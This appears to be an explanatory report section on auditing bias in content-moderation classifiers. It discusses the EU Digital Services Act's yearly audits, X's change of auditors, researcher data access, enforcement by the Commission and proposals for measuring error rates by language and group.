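The clearest improvement in a moderation classifier comes from Perspective's own developers. Borkan and colleagues reported in 2019 that a later version was much better than an early one at giving harmless sentences with the word "homosexual" lower toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it. Outside testers still found in 2024 that terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised Perspective's scores, so the developers had probably reduced the bias without eliminating it.

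### Separating publication from other causes

Even when a repair works, the audit may not have caused it. Companies often retrain their classifiers anyway, and other pressures may lead them to make the same changes. When Facebook's civil rights audit ended in July 2020, for example, civil rights groups were already urging advertisers to boycott the company. The auditors may have influenced which repairs Facebook chose, but it might have made some of them without an audit.

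Meta announced in January 2025 that it would require higher confidence before its filters removed a post. If wrongful removals in Arabic fell after that, the higher threshold could explain the fall even if BSR's recommendations had no effect.

Auditors could measure the effect of publication by choosing at random which findings to publish first. Suppose an audit finds disparities in 12 languages. The auditor publishes the results for six of them, withholds the other six from the public and the company for three months, and then tests all 12 again. If the average gap falls by 3 percentage points in the first six languages and by 1 point in the others, publication probably accounts for about 2 points of the improvement in the first six, though the estimate would be rough with so few languages.

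The delay might make people who use the other six languages wait longer for a repair. It is easier to justify if the auditor has too few staff to prepare all 12 reports at once. The comparison could underestimate the effect of publication, because the same model often handles many languages, and retraining it to fix six may also improve the others.

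## Who should audit, with what access, and who can compel repairs?

Publishing an audit does not oblige a company to act on it. Outside researchers have found most of the known disparities between groups, but they have no access to a platform's internal systems and cannot order repairs. The firms that audit the largest platforms under the DSA have that access, but their published reports contain very little about such disparities.

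### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Lowest | Knows the system best | Can make the repair |
| Paid outside firm | Internal documents, staff and data | The company chooses and pays it | Strong on procedures, less often on machine learning | Can recommend repairs |
| Uninvited researcher | Public posts, rented services, volunteers' data | Highest | Measurement, languages, knowledge of the affected groups | Can publish and complain |
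| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company but exposed to politics | Depends on whom it can hire | Can order repairs and impose fines |

The best argument for letting companies audit themselves is speed. Only the company can test every new model before any user encounters it.

A paid audit firm can read a company's confidential documents, question its engineers and publish a signed opinion that puts the firm's reputation at risk. It can also check whether the company's internal tests are as good as the company claims.

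Uninvited researchers can study questions that no client would pay for. Some have tested, for example, whether commercial moderation services flag harmless sentences about gay people or miss hate speech that contains no slurs. They can also work with the people affected, who may recognise a reclaimed slur that an accountant would not.

A regulator's main advantage is that a company cannot simply refuse an audit. A regulator could also give every platform the same test, which would solve the current problem of companies calculating their accuracy figures on very different samples.

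These strengths suggest a division of labour. The company would run the daily tests, a paid auditor would check them against the raw data, researchers would look for problems that neither had thought of, and the regulator would enforce repairs.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

An API lets software send posts to a classifier and receive scores or labels. It suits controlled comparisons, such as swapping group terms in otherwise identical sentences. But API access reveals only how the classifier responds, and the platform's moderation decisions may differ because it may use a different threshold or add other checks.

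Logged decisions record what the platform did with real posts. If the auditor gets a random sample that includes posts the platform left up, people can label the posts and calculate the false positive and false negative rates. A log of removals alone is not enough to calculate both. The DSA's public database, for example, covers only decisions to restrict content and omits the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a decision was right.

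Inside access can reveal the cause of a disparity. Suppose a classifier gives acceptable Danish and Finnish posts similar scores in API tests, but the logs show that the platform hides twice as many of the Finnish ones. Only someone with inside access could discover that an engineer lowered the Finnish threshold during an election and never raised it again.

### How the DSA's yearly audits work

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give the auditor all relevant data. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of such services, according to Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026).

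The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend measures and a timetable.

The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. It may decline a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit.

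The law also limits conflicts of interest. An auditor may not sell the company other services in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses its auditor and can replace it.

The table gives results from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is itself one of the main DSA auditors.

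| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The percentages leave out duties where the auditor withheld a conclusion, so a duty that went from a negative conclusion in 2024 to a withheld one in 2025 counts as progress. The second round also included services that were not in the first. Liberties, a European civil-liberties network, compared the companies' own risk reports from the two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they handled threats to elections and public debate.

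The grades are also a poor guide to which services moderate well. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive overall opinion in 2025.

The third round was due in late November 2026, but some reports were still missing on 1 December, so there are no totals yet, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check the ages of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but an auditor cannot enforce its findings.

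### X and its two auditors

X has done more than decline recommendations. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, but X hired FTI. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had been investigating X since December 2023.

FTI Consulting's unusually critical *Independent Audit* (2024) concluded that X applied its content rules inconsistently and appeared to treat accounts with many followers or verified status differently. X had also not broken down its accuracy figures by language. FTI could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content fairly, and noted that X's claims of legal or commercial privilege had limited the evidence in some areas.

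FTI also judged X's measures ineffective against systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X told the auditors it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it.

X declined FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the legal duties were unclear, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

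X replaced FTI with BDO for its second audit. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it from time to time, but only X and AliExpress did so among the original 19 services. BDO also belonged to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating. The table compares FTI's findings with the conclusions in BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

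| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply content rules fairly | Inconsistent treatment of accounts | Positive |
| Report on moderation, including the accuracy of automated tools | Too little detail on accuracy and safeguards | Positive |
| Assess systemic risks | Process not rigorous enough | Withheld |
| Reduce systemic risks | Measures ineffective | Withheld |

X may have improved in the meantime, but BDO's tests could not have shown improvement on the first two duties. The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights. BDO's report defines that phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies", and the tests it lists are an inquiry and an inspection of X's published rules. Under that definition, X could meet the standard by following a policy that was unfair to a group.

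BDO listed 11 checks for the reporting duty, on matters such as notices, complaints and government orders. None mentions accuracy or error rates, although the legal text at the top of the same entry requires both.

Both audits ended with a negative overall opinion, but the reasons changed, which someone comparing only the overall opinions would miss. FTI had found failures. BDO reached no negative conclusion on any single duty, and wrote that its overall opinion would have been positive with comments if it had been able to judge the ten provisions under investigation.

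### Why auditors withhold opinions

BDO said it could not identify all the risks that X was breaking the law, or design adequate tests, because it did not have the documents behind the Commission's investigation. EY similarly said it skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook because the Commission might have important evidence EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

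X's public archive of advertisements suggests that an independent audit can be too favourable to a platform. FTI, the auditor, concluded in 2024 that the archive contained the required information, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X partly because essential data were missing. The Commission's decision also addresses a claim about the audit's conclusions, so a mistaken favourable opinion can become part of a legal dispute.

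Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for withholding an assessment of matters under investigation, because Article 37 contains no exception for them. The DSA lets companies remove sensitive details from published reports, but auditors must still assess these matters. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could not blame a lack of access.

Holznagel has the better argument. If auditors withhold every conclusion that an investigation might contradict, the most suspicious parts of a platform get the least auditing, sometimes for years. An auditor can instead publish the evidence it has seen and warn that the Commission may have more. For example, the auditor can report that a classifier flags 6 percent of acceptable posts in one language and 3 percent in another without deciding whether the gap is illegal.

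### Has any DSA audit measured errors by group?

No published DSA audit appears to have measured a classifier's false positive or false negative rate for different groups. FTI came closest when it criticised the lack of accuracy figures by language and the different treatment of prominent accounts, but its summary of findings gives no error rates. Confidential versions of the reports could contain such tests, though little in the published versions suggests that they do.

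KPMG's overview of the second round of audits says that auditors checked whether companies publish the required figures. On the duty that includes accuracy by language, three services received negative conclusions and seven received comments. KPMG does not mention any auditor labelling a sample of posts in each language and calculating the errors. It also reports that auditors found every service enforced its rules diligently and objectively, but they based this mostly on procedures they had examined under other duties.

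Several auditors explicitly avoided judging algorithms. In its first report on YouTube, EY warned that algorithms may be biased but declined to give any assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY also stated in its contract with Meta that it would not interpret the law. It left Meta to define ambiguous terms, and Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours.

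Outsiders sometimes find a disparity with very simple tests. In March 2025, EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, complained that X sent trusted flaggers to an online form that failed in every EU language version except English. Trusted flaggers are organisations that report illegal content, and platforms must handle their reports first. FTI had warned in 2024 that X's help pages sent trusted flaggers to the wrong place. BDO's audit covered the month of the complaint but reached no negative conclusion on X's duty to prioritise these reports.

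The law already allows auditors to do much more. The rules for DSA audits let auditors test algorithms at any time, and require them to do so when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Published research on biased classifiers could justify such doubts. The Commission could say that it expects auditors to compare error rates in at least the main official languages, on samples much larger than the 25 cases EY typically checked.

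### Yearly audits of systems that keep changing

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) argues that the DSA's auditors use methods designed for accounts and office software. Under the international standard they follow, auditors inspect documents, interview staff, watch procedures being carried out and repeat some of those procedures themselves. This approach works if a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, which is not a safe assumption for a recommendation system or classifier.

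Researchers studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommendations, advertising and minors. They found that auditors tested the same duty in different ways. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a user changed the settings, but for Facebook, EY checked only that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG admitted that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system.

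In the study, auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach worse conclusions than those who made confident claims with little published evidence. That gives auditors a reason to be vague. The study did not cover moderation classifiers, but the same incentive would discourage an auditor from admitting that a Maltese sample was too small.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding automated tests of live platforms. For example, test accounts could pose as teenagers and adults with the same interests, use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and record which advertisements they see. If the teenagers did not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling them. This rule is seriously flawed because an audit with too few accounts would find no significant difference, and so would fault even a platform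 that had followed the law. The researchers warn that current tests are hard to build, oversimplify how people behave and often fail to replicate.

Auditors could use test accounts to post the same harmless sentences in several languages and record which ones the platform hides. This would measure wrongful removals on the platform itself. Testing for missed hate speech this way would expose real people to abuse, so a regulator could instead require the platform to run test posts through its full moderation system without publishing them.

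### Researcher access and legal risk

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who study systemic risks and meet conditions on independence and data security can ask a platform directly for data that are already public. Researchers attached to recognised research organisations can apply for private data through a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the platform. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes the Commission's detailed rules for vetted researchers, adopted in July 2025 and in effect since that October.

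Access to private data could, in principle, supply what outside audits of classifiers have lacked. Researchers could request a random sample of posts in two languages, including posts the platform left up, with each post's score, the threshold and the platform's decision. They should ask for a new sample every month to follow changes over time.

The right covers only research on systemic risks in the EU. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request if it lacks the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers must protect users' privacy. They can publish any disparity they find, but the platform does not have to respond to their findings, although it must respond to a paid auditor's recommendations.

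Researchers who collect data without permission risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with volunteers' help. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it obtained data for its reports on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending a lawsuit can take a lot of a small group's time and money, even if the company loses.

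In 2020, a US federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms of service. The ruling did not stop companies from closing the researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract. A broader safe harbour would protect researchers from both if they acted in good faith, safeguarded personal data and published their methods.

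In the EU, a company cannot simply use its terms of service to block researchers who qualify for access to public data. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because it obstructed this access, including by banning researchers from collecting public posts automatically.

### Who can compel a repair?

The Commission has the strongest powers under the DSA. It can order a platform to change its practices, fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and add daily penalties if the platform does not comply. A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. According to Peers, courts have not yet settled whether users can sue a platform for breaking the DSA.

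Enforcement is slow. By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, only three of which had ended. Two led to binding commitments, and the third to a €120 million fine for X.

In that case, the Commission faulted X for its advertising archive, its misleading verification badges and its obstruction of researchers. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X had 90 working days to submit a plan for the archive and researcher access. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted a plan on 15 July 2026. The Commission gave X six months to carry it out, after which X must submit an audit of the measures. That audit will arrive more than three years after the investigation began, and the part concerning illegal content was still open when the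 Commission imposed the fine.

The required audit is still a useful model for classifiers. The Commission could require a platform to reduce a disparity by a certain date and then prove the improvement on new posts. None of the violations X was fined for concerned error rates across groups, so this use of the DSA remains untested.

Outsiders have little power to make the Commission itself more open. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had wrongly refused to release X's report on its systemic risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission had argued in part that it needed to protect X's independent audit, which was still under way. The Ombudsman was not convinced, but could not force the Commission to follow its recommendations.

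Meta has agreed to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its broader recommendations. In October 2026, the Board called for ways to audit moderation by large language models. The Board could use its confidential access to Meta's new system to help design such audits, but it could not make Meta retrain the model if the results were poor.

### Should the law limit error rates?

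A binding limit would give an audit's findings immediate consequences. For example, a law could require every large platform to keep its false positive rate below 2 percent in each official language. Without such a limit, a platform can reject an auditor's advice for a year or more, as X and Pornhub have done, and it has little commercial reason to improve its service in a language with few speakers.

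EFF objects to governments dictating how platforms design their moderation. A government that can demand fewer missed violations could use the same power to suppress its critics, especially if it also influences what counts as a violation. Even if the government meant well, a limit on missed hate speech would encourage platforms to lower their thresholds for removing posts and so remove more acceptable ones.

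Limiting both error rates would prevent that trade-off, but a classifier that ranks posts poorly might not meet both limits at any threshold. The company would then have to improve the classifier, pay for more human review or stop automated removals for that group. It could also try to appear to meet the limits by choosing an easy test sample or a convenient definition of an error.

The case for requiring companies to measure their classifiers' errors is currently stronger than the case for limiting those errors. A law could specify the sampling method and the groups to compare, and require published counts, with a public answer and a retest after each finding. The company would still decide how to design its classifier. After several years of comparable results, legislators could judge whether any limit was realistic. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services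 Act* invites evidence for an evaluation of that act, so auditors could propose such rules there.

Even reporting duties are controversial in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court held that the requirement probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. A duty to publish error rates might be easier to defend because error rates are facts about performance, but a company could argue that the categories express an opinion.

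American officials have also opposed the DSA itself, which many Republicans call censorship. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. According to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, the US government will join the effort to overturn X's fine. Researchers who need American visas or funding may therefore hesitate to audit American platforms, even when European law gives them access.

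### When a platform buys its classifier

Many platforms license their classifiers from another company. The DSA places its moderation duties on the platform, even when the vendor's classifier is at fault. This is reasonable, since the platform chooses the vendor and usually sets the threshold and the policy. But only the vendor can retrain a closed model or explain why it scores text in one language badly.

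An auditor can often separate the platform's responsibility from the vendor's. If the scores for one language are simply too high, the platform can raise its threshold for that language until the vendor corrects the scores. If the classifier ranks posts poorly in that language, the platform needs a better model or more human reviewers.

Auditors should not accept a contract as proof that a vendor has done what it promised. When EY checked whether Meta's advertising system used sensitive personal data, its evidence included contract terms that made advertisers responsible for the data in their campaigns. A platform could similarly produce a contract in which its vendor promises an unbiased classifier, but the auditor would still have to test the classifier.

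The contract should instead require the vendor to give the platform's auditor access to the model, give notice before changing it, and keep the old version available for retests. Small platforms may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. One public audit of a widely used classifier could help all those that use it, although each would still have to test its own threshold, policy and posts.
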